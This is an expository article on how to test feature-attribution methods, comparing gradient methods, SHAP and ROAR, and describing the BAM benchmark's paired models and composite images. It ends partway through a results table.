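# Relative feature importance as a benchmark for attribution methods: paired models, paired inputs and comparison metrics

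## Feature attribution and why its correctness is hard to check

Feature attribution is a branch of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of machine-learning models understandable to people. An attribution method takes a trained model, one input and one of the model's outputs for that input, and scores each input feature by its importance to that output. Features are columns such as salary and credit history in a table of loan applications, and usually pixels in an image. The scores for all the features of one input form an attribution map, which for images usually appears as a heatmap and is often called a saliency map.

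Analysts use such maps to find out whether a model relies on something it should not. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known case in which a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It is hard to check whether a map is correct because researchers don't already know which features matter to the model, which is why they need an attribution method. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) proposes one way to get around this, which is to arrange models and inputs so that at least the order of importance is known, and then test whether a method reproduces that order.

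### A four-pixel example

Suppose an image has four pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, where 0 is black and 1 is white. A model computes its score for the class "cat" as 4x₁ + x₂ + 2x₄, so this image scores 3.3. The formula does not use the third pixel.

One attribution method might return the weights, (4, 1, 0, 2). Another might return what each pixel adds to the score, (0.8, 0.9, 0, 1.6). Pixel 1 matters most in the first map but comes third in the second, behind pixels 4 and 2. Neither calculation contains an error, because the weights measure how far the score would move if a pixel changed, while the second set of values measures how much of the present score each pixel supplies. Only the third pixel has an indisputable attribution, which is zero. This model is simple enough to read at a glance, whereas a typical photograph classifier has some 150,000 input values and tens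 of millions of weights.

### Seven methods

Seven methods recur in the comparisons below. Here f(x) is the model's score for one class, usually the logit, which is the value before the network converts its scores into probabilities.

The plain gradient (or vanilla gradient) is the derivative of that score with respect to each pixel, ∂f/∂xᵢ. It measures how fast the score changes as the pixel changes slightly, and a single backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel. In the example, it gives the first map, (4, 1, 0, 2).

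Gradient times input produces the second map by multiplying each derivative by the pixel's value, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. A pixel with value zero always gets a score of zero, even if the model depends heavily on that pixel being black.

Integrated gradients averages the model's gradients along a straight path from a baseline image x′, often all black, to the real image x. Feature i's score is (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα, where f is the model's output. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Using the whole path helps where the model's output has levelled off. For example, if f(x) = min(x, 1) and x = 2, the plain gradient is 0, but integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives the input a score of 1, the full change in output.

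SmoothGrad makes N copies of an image x, adds random noise to each, and averages their attribution maps: (1/N) Σ e(x + zⱼ), where e is the underlying attribution method and zⱼ is the noise added to copy j. The averaging is meant to remove the speckle that makes gradient maps hard to read.

Guided backpropagation alters the backward pass. Most image networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. During the backward pass, guided backpropagation also sets every negative signal that reaches a ReLU to zero, so the result is no longer the gradient of the model's score. Wang and colleagues consider the method's inability to identify negative influences on the output a clear drawback.

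Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, which outputs a stack of coarse activation grids, A₁ to A_K. It multiplies each grid by a weight wₖ, the average gradient of the class score over that grid, then sums the weighted grids and keeps the positive part, ReLU(Σ wₖAₖ). Enlarged to the size of the image, the map shows a soft blob rather than the fine lines that the other methods produce.

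TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) scores a human concept instead of producing an attribution map. The user supplies images that show the concept, such as dogs, and images that do not. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer, and the direction it finds represents "dog". The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which a small step in that direction raises the class score, so it describes the whole class rather than a single prediction.

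### Correct maps and convincing maps

An attribution method produces a false positive when it scores a feature as more important than it is, and a false negative when it scores one as less important. If a method explains the snow-dependent wolf classifier by highlighting the wolf's face, its map contains a false positive on the face and a false negative on the snow. Most people would find this map more convincing than the correct one, which highlights the snow.

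*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, since people would already have to understand the model to recognise a faithful explanation. They also argue that testing whether explanations improve people's decisions does not measure faithfulness. For example, a system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because highlighted punctuation would alert them to wrong answers, even though every highlight would be arbitrary.

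An image attribution map that traces an object's outline looks like an explanation whether or not the model uses those edges. Yang and Kim cite work by Adebayo and colleagues in which some methods produced visually identical maps before and after the researchers randomised the network's parameters.

The wolf classifier also shows that "ground truth" can mean either what determines the label in the data, here the animal, or what determines the trained model's prediction, here the snow. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) explicitly distinguishes the two and defines the true explanation as the features that influence the prediction, even if the model relies on a spurious correlation. Ground truth in this second sense determines whether an attribution method is correct.

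It is easy to confuse the features that determine the labels with the features a model uses, especially with artificial data, where the designer knows exactly what produced the labels. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) point out in *XAI-Units* that importance scores derived from the process that generated the data may not match an imperfectly trained model. Even good models may differ from one another. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models across 24 datasets and found that models with the same predictions could get substantially different attributions, particularly when one was tree-based and the other linear. The attribution methods may account for some of this difference, but we would also expect it if the models had learned to use different features.

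### Removing the important pixels

Deletion tests evaluate an attribution method without relying on human judgement. The tester ranks the pixels of an image by their attribution scores, replaces the top-ranked ones with a neutral value such as grey, runs the model again and records how far its accuracy or confidence falls. A steep fall counts in the method's favour.

The weakness of this test is that greyed-out images look nothing like the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ResNet-50 classifier, trained on ImageNet photographs, reached 76.68% accuracy on clean images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images with the same share of pixels replaced reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the task was still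 there. By this comparison, roughly 63 of the 76 percentage points that the original network lost were due to the inputs being unlike its training data.

A deletion test can therefore reward a bad ranking. In a second experiment, Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, only four of which were informative about the label, and ranked the features in exactly the wrong order. When the model was not retrained, accuracy still fell quickly as they removed uninformative features, which made the ranking look good.

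Insertion tests, which start from a blank image and restore the top-ranked pixels first, have a related problem. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) reports that black inputs with no content can drive a classifier to high confidence. So a high insertion score does not establish that the model reached its answer the same way it did on the original image.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues addressed this problem with ROAR (remove and retrain), which deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the modified data and measures its accuracy. Because the network has been trained on images with missing pixels, a drop in accuracy should mean lost information. The procedure requires a lot of computation. Testing 18 ways of scoring pixels on three datasets at several levels of deletion took 540 modified datasets, with five networks trained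 on each. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better. One squares the maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

Hooker and colleagues concede that the retrained network is not the network that the method explained. They argue that when accuracy drops, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original model as well. That is reasonable, but it does not cover cases where accuracy stays high. For example, both the snow and the animal's shape may predict "wolf", while the original model uses only the snow. A correct map ranks the snow first. When the tester deletes the snow and retrains, the new network learns the shape instead, accuracy stays high, and the correct map scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues know that redundancy can hide a drop, so they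 measure accuracy at several levels of deletion to catch it later, when the last redundant feature is removed. Even then, the test measures how much information about the label is left in the images, which is ground truth in the first sense. *GANMEX* (2020) also argues that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of a dataset more than how well it explains a particular model.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the retrained network can also use the positions of the deleted pixels as an extra cue. A later test called ROAD skips the retraining and replaces the deleted pixels with estimated values. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), ROAD was developed because the shape of the deleted area reveals information about the class.

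The shape of the deleted area strongly affects the score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, erased half of each image in a dataset of bird photographs without using any model. Retrained accuracy was 71% when the erased pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed a single randomly placed rectangle, so ROAR would score the rectangle as a much better explanation. They also blurred real attribution maps. Blurring cannot add information about the model, because its only input is the map. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81.

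The same paper gives a small constructed example. The label equals the first of two coin flips, and the map ranks highest whichever flip the model is supposed to rely on, sometimes the first and sometimes the second. If a fixed map that always ranks the first flip highest replaces this one, deleting the top-ranked flip always destroys the label information. The score therefore improves, even though the new map no longer depends on the model.

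### When methods disagree

Without a dependable test, users cannot tell which of two conflicting maps is correct. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them conflict. In 86% of the responses to a follow-up survey, people either fell back on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

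Four years later, methods still give contradictory explanations of the same model, which *GRANITE* (2026) attributes to differences in how they divide credit between features that act jointly and how they treat correlated features. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) adds that a single method can also give contradictory explanations when its settings change. In the four-pixel example, changing the baseline of integrated gradients changes which pixel ranks first. A black baseline gives (0.8, 0.9, 0, 1.6), where pixel 4 has the largest score, while a white baseline gives (−3.2, −0.1, 0, −0.4), where pixel 1 has by far the largest score in magnitude.

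Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from such cases that asking which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because each method defines importance in its own way. This is a reasonable objection when comparing exact values, since even a constructed ground truth depends on a chosen definition. For tabular data, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define a feature's true importance as the change in the model's output when the feature decreases by a hundredth of its range. The plain gradient reached a similarity of 0.98 out of 1 with this ground truth, compared with 0.64 for integrated gradients. But the change in output over such a small step is nearly a gradient already, so the definition favours the plain gradient.

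An order of importance is easier to establish than exact amounts. Suppose a second four-pixel model has a weight of 3 on the third pixel and is otherwise identical to the first. The plain gradient for that pixel rises from 0 to 3, and gradient times input rises from 0 to 1.5. The two methods give different amounts, but both indicate that the pixel matters more to the second model. Practitioners also read attribution maps for the order of features. Of the 25 practitioners Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 24 said that the raw scores of different methods are not directly comparable, while 18 treated a different order among the top features as a disagreement.

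Yang and Kim start from a case in which the training data imply which of two features should matter less. Suppose every training image of every class has the same grey square pasted into it. The square carries no information about the label, so a model trained on these images should rely on it less than on the part of the scene it covers, though nobody can tell how much less. A map that scores the square above the covered pixels contains a false positive, and establishing this requires neither a retrained model nor an image unlike those in the training set. This still assumes that the trained model relies less on the square, which Yang and Kim had to check by experiment for BAM, the benchmark they built on this idea.

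## What it means for a feature to matter more to one model or in one input

The claim that a pasted square matters less than the scene behind it compares two images, one with the square and one without. Other claims about relative importance compare two features of the same image, or the same feature in two models. Each kind of comparison needs different evidence and requires something different of an attribution method.

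### Four comparisons

The most familiar comparison is between two features in one input, as in "The snow mattered more than the wolf's face." A method gets this right if it gives the snow the higher score. Such claims are hard to verify even when the whole model is known. In the four-pixel example, either pixel 1 or pixel 4 could count as the most important.

A comparison between models keeps the input and the feature the same and changes the model. For example, the two four-pixel models give the third pixel weights of 0 and 3. Yang and Kim define relative feature importance as how important a feature is to one model relative to another. A correct method gives the feature a higher score under the model that relies on it more. The tester doesn't need to know how the feature ranks against the others, but the two scores need a common scale because they come from separate maps.

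A comparison between inputs keeps the model the same and changes one region of the input. For example, one input could be a photograph of a bamboo forest and the other a copy with a dog pasted into it. If the model relies less on the dog than on the bamboo it covers, that region's average attribution score should be lower in the copy.

Finally, importance should sometimes be equal, as when two models give the same output for every possible input or two features play interchangeable roles in a formula. Yang and Kim add pairs of images in which one contains an extra object that barely changes the model's output, and they expect the score of the object's region to stay about the same. A method that returned the same map for everything would pass many such tests, so they are informative only alongside tests where the scores should differ.

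### Shapley values and consistency

The best-known axiom for comparing models comes from game theory. In the 1950s Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group of players earns together. Each player receives the average amount by which the group's earnings rise when that player joins, taken over every order in which the players could join. In attribution, the players are features and the earnings are the model's output. Feature i's Shapley value is

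φᵢ = Σ |S|!(M − |S| − 1)!/M! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where M is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the value of having only the features in S. The rule that supplies v(S) is the characteristic function. With two features, the formula for the first reduces to ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})].

Young's monotonicity axiom (1985) compares two games with the same players. If a player adds at least as much to every group in one game as in the other, that player should not receive less in the first. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted this to models under the name consistency. Suppose that for two models f and f′ and one input x,

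f′ₓ(S ∪ {i}) − f′ₓ(S) ≥ fₓ(S ∪ {i}) − fₓ(S) for every set S of other features,

where fₓ(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. Then feature i's score under f′ must be at least its score under f. This is an exact statement of the comparison between models.

The plain gradient violates consistency, the requirement that a feature's score not fall when a model changes to rely more on that feature. With a baseline of 0, removing the feature at x = 2 lowers the output of f(x) = 0.4x by 0.8 and the output of f′(x) = min(x, 1) by 1, but the gradient is 0.4 in the first model and 0 in the second. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) reports that the attribution methods then in use for models made of many decision trees also violated consistency.

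Consistency alone is easy to satisfy, because a method that scores every feature zero never lowers a score. Lundberg and Lee therefore combine it with two other properties. Local accuracy requires the feature scores, plus a base value for when no features are known, to add up to the model's output. Missingness requires an absent feature to score zero. They show that among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values have all three properties.

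This result assumes a rule for removing a feature, and *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) includes that rule among the premises when restating the result. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, replaces the model's output with its expected value given the remaining features. Other rules give different Shapley values.

The consistency axiom's condition is also demanding, because if a feature adds more to one model in some contexts and more to the other in different contexts, the axiom does not determine which model the feature should have the higher attribution in. Young's version also applies to comparisons between inputs, since we can treat the forest with the dog and the forest without it as two games with the same players. If the bamboo adds at least as much as the dog would, whichever other parts of the image are present, the region's Shapley value should be at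 least as high without the dog. But nobody can check every combination of parts in a photograph, so benchmark designers have to establish by experiment which input the region matters more in.

### Sensitivity and implementation invariance

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They justified the method with axioms because they could not think of an experiment that distinguished a faulty attribution method from a faulty model or from the side effects of altering the images.

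Part (a) of their sensitivity axiom requires a non-zero score for a feature if an input and its baseline differ only in that feature and get different predictions. The plain gradient fails this test on min(x, 1) at x = 2, and guided backpropagation can fail in the same way. Part (a) compares two inputs, but it rules out only a score of zero and does not determine which of two regions should score higher.

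Part (b) requires a score of zero for any feature that the model's function does not depend on. This is useful for comparing models when only one uses the feature, because the feature's score for the other model must be zero.

The implementation invariance axiom requires an attribution method to give identical attributions for two networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs, however differently the networks are built. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a network with more parameters than it needs may represent the same function with two different sets of parameter values, and that training can end at either. Methods based on ordinary gradients satisfy the axiom because the gradient depends only on the function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) also lists SmoothGrad and SHAP as satisfying it. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance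 propagation do not, because they pass finite differences backwards through the layers instead of gradients, and their results can depend on the intermediate steps. A pair of equivalent networks can therefore be used to test an attribution method.

Sundararajan and colleagues use symmetry to define when two features should count equally. If swapping two features never changes the function's output, and the two have the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline, they must get the same score. Among methods that add up gradients along a single path from baseline to input, only integrated gradients has this property. Shapley values also have it, since they average over many paths.

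The two methods can still rank features differently. For min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives x₁ the whole output of 1 and x₂ nothing, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. Shapley values give each feature ½, because neither raises the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these results "somewhat subjective".

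The same function shows that integrated gradients violates consistency. It has the same values as x₁x₂/3 at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 3). If removing a feature means setting it to zero, each feature makes the same contributions in both models, so consistency requires equal scores. But integrated gradients gives x₂ a score of 0 in the first model and ½ in the second, because the two functions differ at the points in between. No method satisfies every reasonable axiom, so users have to decide which comparisons they need.

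### The same feature on three scales

Even when the attribution methods agree, the order between two models can depend on how the tester compares their scores. Consider two models at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of zero:

A = 3x₁ + x₂
C = 6x₁ + 6x₂

The plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give (3, 1) for A and (6, 6) for C, but it is unclear whether x₁ matters more to A or to C.

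| Scale | x₁ in A | x₁ in C | x₁ matters more to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in output when x₁ is removed | 3 | 6 | C |
| Share of the output | 75% | 50% | A |
| Score after rescaling each map to a maximum of 1 | 1 | 1 | neither |

Consistency applies to the first scale and requires the score under C to be at least the score under A. But raw changes may not be comparable between networks. Doubling all of an image classifier's class scores doesn't change the label it chooses for any image, yet it makes every feature appear to matter twice as much.

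Shares avoid this problem but introduce others. If A became 3x₁ + 9x₂, the share of x₁ would fall from 75% to 25%, even though removing x₁ would still change the output by 3. Shares are also hard to interpret when positive and negative scores nearly cancel. For example, with scores of 3 and −2.9, the first feature's share is 3,000%.

Yang and Kim rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 before averaging the scores in a region. Their model contrast score, the difference between a region's averages under two models, therefore depends on how strong the region is compared with the strongest pixels in the same map. Rescaling can hide or even reverse the order of two models by how much a feature matters to them. If C were 6x₁ + 12x₂, the rescaled score of x₁ would be 1 in A and 0.5 in C, even though removing x₁ would still have twice the effect in C.

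Any ranking of models by how much a feature matters to them therefore needs a stated scale. The choice of scale matters least when one of the models does not use the feature, since its score should be zero on all three scales. That is a good reason to build a benchmark from models that differ greatly in their use of a feature, rather than from models like A and C.

### Do Shapley values mislead about relative importance?

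Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness result is one of the main arguments for SHAP, one of the most widely used attribution methods. Since 2023, Xuanxiang Huang, Joao Marques-Silva and their co-authors have argued that even exact Shapley values, as SHAP defines them, can rank the features within a single input in the wrong order.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared the feature rankings from the SHAP software with those from exact Shapley values for small classifiers, and the two almost never matched. The software's approximations could explain this mismatch, but the exact values also disagreed with a logical definition of relevance.

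The definition starts from the abductive explanation, a set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. The set must also be minimal, meaning that dropping any feature from it loses the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise. Suppose a classifier returns x₂ when x₁ = 1 and x₃ when x₁ = 0. At (1, 0, 1) it returns 0. Fixing x₁ and x₂ guarantees this result, and no other minimal set does, so x₃ is irrelevant.

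Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a counterexample with only two features, each equal to 0 or 1:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

The input to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1. Fixing x₁ = 1 guarantees this output, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant. SHAP's characteristic function is the average output over the features that are left free. That average is 0.75 with nothing fixed, 1 with x₁ fixed, 1.25 with x₂ fixed and 1 with both fixed. The Shapley values are

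x₁: ½(1 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1.25) = 0
x₂: ½(1.25 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25.

The relevant feature scores zero and the irrelevant one gets all the credit.

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) measured how common such cases are by checking all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.72% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one for at least one input. Of the 1,048,544 individual predictions, this happened in 105,184, or about 10%. An irrelevant feature ranked first in only 1,664 predictions, or 0.16%.

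In one of those cases, from a small decision tree, the irrelevant feature scored 0.172 and the three relevant ones scored −0.120 each. Marques-Silva and Huang argue that the different signs don't explain the result, because the irrelevant feature plays no part in producing or changing the prediction. They also found many functions in which an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one whose score had the same sign.

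The problem also occurs in larger models and continuous ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist for Boolean functions with any number of variables, and Létoffé and colleagues construct a continuous function with the same fault. For numerical outputs, however, they need a threshold δ and ignore changes in output smaller than it. The set of relevant features can change with δ, so the logical definition also needs a stated scale.

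### What the counterexample establishes

The arithmetic in the two-feature case is undisputed, but whether the result is misleading depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Létoffé and colleagues (2026) define a misleading score as one that conflicts with logical relevance, so anyone who accepts that definition must accept that the result is misleading.

The Shapley value of 0.25 for x₂ averages two cases. When x₁ is unknown, learning that x₂ = 1 rules out the output of −0.5 and raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25. When x₁ is already known to be 1, learning x₂ adds nothing. Shapley values are a reasonable summary of how information about each feature moves the expected output, but a user who reads 0.25 as "changing x₂ would have changed this prediction" will be wrong. The zero for x₁ is more troubling because it comes from two effects that cancel, and a user can't distinguish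 that from a feature with no effect.

Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence of SHAP that acknowledges its limitations but appeals to its "demonstrated effectiveness", its part in scientific discoveries and more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper. They reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. This seems right, because a method can be useful in most applications and still rank some features in the wrong order, and a citation count doesn't measure how often that happens.

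The objection also applies to comparisons between models, such as between the counterexample and a second model, x₁ + 0.1x₂, with the same possible inputs. At (1, 1), x₂ is relevant to the second model, because changing it alters the output, but its Shapley value is only 0.05. In the counterexample, x₂ is irrelevant but has a Shapley value of 0.25. Consistency does not determine in which model x₂ should get the higher attribution, because x₂ adds more to the counterexample when x₁ is unknown (0.5 against 0.05) and more to the second model when x₁ is known (0.05 against 0). A benchmark built on this pair would mostly test whether a method used the designer's definition of importance.

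### Repairs to SHAP

In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) attribute the problem to the characteristic function, no longer to Shapley values themselves, and propose replacements. *The Explanation Game* (2025) uses one based on sufficiency, as do Létoffé and colleagues (2026). This function, v(S), is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the counterexample, v is 1 for {1} and {1, 2} and 0 for the other sets, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. In general, a feature's score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

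The repaired scores lose information about the size of each feature's effect. When each feature in models A and C is either 0 or 1, changing either feature at (1, 1) changes the output, so the output is guaranteed only if both are fixed. The repaired scores are therefore (½, ½) for both models, even though x₁ has three times the weight of x₂ in A. With a threshold of δ = 2, altering x₂ in A no longer counts as a change, so the scores for A become (1, 0), while those for C stay at (½, ½). Ignoring size is appropriate for a classifier whose labels have no numerical meaning, but less so for anyone who wants to know how much a feature contributes.

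Computation is another obstacle. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which mainly concerns explanations of database queries, treats the drawbacks of SHAP as real and suggests other measures derived from Shapley values. It also notes that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifiers, so no measure that always respects relevance can be computed efficiently in general. nuSHAP, the software that implements the repair, therefore estimates the scores and, for complex models, checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs. A feature that looks irrelevant on the sample may be relevant on an input outside it.

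In 2026, Létoffé and colleagues compared the top-ranked features from nuSHAP and SHAP on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits. When they ranked SHAP's features by absolute score, the average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.00 on the digits to 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which is too strong for iris, although its four features leave little room for two rankings to differ. The low overlap on the other datasets shows that the choice of characteristic function has a large effect in practice, but it can't show which ranking is correct, since the two programs measure different things.

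### The statistic named Relative Feature Importance

*Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) uses the phrase in a different sense. Its statistic measures how much a feature contributes to a model's performance over a whole dataset, relative to a chosen set of other features. It does not compare two models or two inputs, or explain individual predictions.

König and colleagues' statistic generalises two older ones. Permutation feature importance shuffles one feature's values across the dataset and measures how much worse the model performs. Conditional feature importance does the same while preserving the feature's relationship to all the other features, so it measures what the feature adds beyond them. König and colleagues let the analyst choose which relationships to preserve. For example, if a model of loan defaults benefits from postcode only because it indicates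 income, postcode might look important when shuffled freely but have almost no importance when its relationship to income is preserved. The analyst can also include variables that were unavailable when the model was trained.

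## How the BAM dataset and models fix an order of importance

Yang and Kim use the training data to influence how much a model relies on a feature, then test the trained model to see whether this worked. Kim had tried a smaller version in the paper that introduced TCAV, a method that scores human concepts.

### Photographs with captions

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collected photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote captions at the bottom. In one version of the dataset, every caption named the class, such as "cab" for a cab. In the noisier versions, they replaced the correct caption with a random word, such as "rabbit", in a chosen share of the images. They trained four networks, each on a version with a different noise level.

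A network could learn to recognise the object, read the caption, or do both. Kim and colleagues tested each network on photographs without captions to find out which it had done. They concluded that the network had relied on the picture if accuracy stayed high, and on the caption if it fell. They called the result an "approximated ground truth".

The test proved necessary because a network may not use a perfect clue in its training data, and its reliance on the same kind of clue can differ between classes. On cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, even the one whose training captions were always correct. On cucumbers, accuracy without captions was lower when the training captions were more reliable.

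TCAV scores closely followed this approximate ground truth. Attribution maps did worse in a study where 50 online workers looked at maps from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. The workers got the order right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they were about as likely to be highly confident when wrong as when right.

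This result doesn't show whether the maps were wrong or people misread them, and Yang and Kim note that the experiment included no quantitative metric for the maps. The caption-free test also removes only one of the two features. A network that does well without captions may still use them when they are present. BAM removes each feature in turn, and its metrics compare attribution scores directly instead of relying on people's impressions.

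### From "ground truth" to "relative importance"

BAM was originally called BIM. The PyPI download page for the first software package, *BIM*, gives the paper's title as *BIM: Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Interpretability Methods with Ground Truth*. The conclusion of that version of the paper described the networks as "a set of models with ground truth".

In the November 2019 revision, which has the new name, Yang and Kim now claim to control only a feature's relative importance, by changing how often it occurs in the training data. Lee and colleagues likewise list BAM as a benchmark with synthetic data but no ground truth.

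### One set of images, two sets of labels

BAM takes its objects from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects, and its backgrounds from MiniPlaces, a collection of scenes. Yang and Kim chose ten object classes, including backpacks, birds and dogs, and ten scene classes, including bamboo forests, bedrooms and corn fields. They rescaled each object to between a third and a half of the scene image and pasted it at a random location. If those fractions refer to width and height, the object's bounding box covers between a ninth and a quarter of the image.

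The BAM dataset has 1,000 images for each of the 100 combinations of object and scene, or 100,000 in total. It excludes any scene that already contained something from the ten object classes. Each composite image has an object label, which the object model learns to predict, and a scene label, which the scene model learns to predict. Both models use the same 90,000 images for training and 10,000 for validation, according to PyPI's *BAM*, the download page for the renamed package.

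Both models are ResNet-50 networks. Yang and Kim started from weights trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned all the layers on BAM. Since the models share an architecture, starting weights and training images, any large difference in how they use the dog should come from the labels.

Dogs appear in as many bedrooms as corn fields, so seeing a dog leaves the probability of each scene at 10%. Knowing the scene doesn't help predict the object either. The random placement and the filtering remove other clues. For example, if dogs always appeared on the left in bedrooms and on the right in corn fields, a dog's position would reveal the scene even if every image contained a dog.

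### Testing the two models

Yang and Kim removed the object from the test images by restoring the original scene, and removed the scene by filling the background with grey. These are the accuracies that Yang and Kim report:

| Test images | Object model | Scene model |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene together | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on a grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene with no object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

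When the object is removed, the object model's accuracy falls by 81.4 percentage points, while the scene model's rises by 1.5. Objects therefore clearly matter more to the object model.

The two figures near 10% are the least informative about the models. Any classifier has to guess the object label when an image contains no object, and with ten equally common classes a guess is right 10% of the time. The figures are more useful as a check on the dataset, because a model that had found an accidental link between scenes and objects could have scored above chance.

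The object model's 91.1% accuracy on the composites is the strongest evidence that it uses objects. Since the scene carries no information about the object label, the model can only reach that accuracy by using the pasted object, including the outline where it meets the background. The same reasoning applies to the scene model's use of the scene.

The scene model may also use the objects, although its 95.5% accuracy on plain scenes shows that it doesn't need them.

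The composites resemble the training data, but the altered images that Yang and Kim used for verification don't, since every training image had both a scene and an object. This mismatch does little to weaken the result, because each BAM model became slightly more accurate when the feature it didn't need was missing, whereas Hooker and colleagues' network failed on heavily altered images.

### The confidence figures do not match

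Yang and Kim also measured how removing the object changed the scene model's confidence. They report that confidence rose in 86.7% of correctly classified images and stayed roughly the same in the rest. But the figure they cite gives 79.5% for the scene model and 86.7% for the object model, which was tested by removing the scene. They probably quoted the wrong column.

Both figures are clear majorities, but if 79.5% is correct, confidence didn't rise in 20.5% of images, rather than 13.3%. This matters for any test that expects the scene pixels to score higher than the object in every pair of images, because the change in confidence wouldn't support that order in about one pair in five.

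### Ten scene models and one dog

The object and scene models differ about as much as two models of the same images can. Yang and Kim also wanted smaller differences, so they trained ten more scene models, varying how useful a dog was for identifying the scene.

Yang and Kim call the dog a common feature, meaning a recognisable set of pixels that appears in every example of one or more classes. Its commonality, k, is the number of classes it appears in divided by the total number of classes. With ten scene classes, k = 0.1 means every bamboo forest has a dog and no other scene does, while k = 0.3 could mean every bamboo forest, bedroom and corn field has one. They made a set of 10,000 images for each value of k from 0.1 to 1.0 and trained one scene classifier on each set.

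"Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance" expects a dog to matter more to the model when fewer classes have one. For an image that contains a dog, this follows from the class probabilities. If the ten classes are equally common and k is the fraction of them that have dogs, the probability that an image with a dog is a bamboo forest is 1/(10k). This falls from 100% at k = 0.1 to 10% at k = 1.0, where the dog does not help identify the class.

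To check that the models behaved this way, Yang and Kim removed the dog from test images of bamboo forests, a class they chose at random from those that always had the dog. The first two accuracy columns below are theirs, and the drop is the difference between them. The second column is the probability from the formula above.

| k | Probability of bamboo forest, given a dog | Accuracy with dog | Accuracy without dog | Drop in points |
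|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 97% | 78% | 19 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 98% | 77% | 21 |
| 0.3 | 33% | 96% | 81% | 15 |
| 0.4 | 25% | 95% | 75% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 96% | 78% | 18 |
| 0.6 | 17% | 95% | 81% | 14 |
| 0.7 | 14% | 92% | 93% | −1 |
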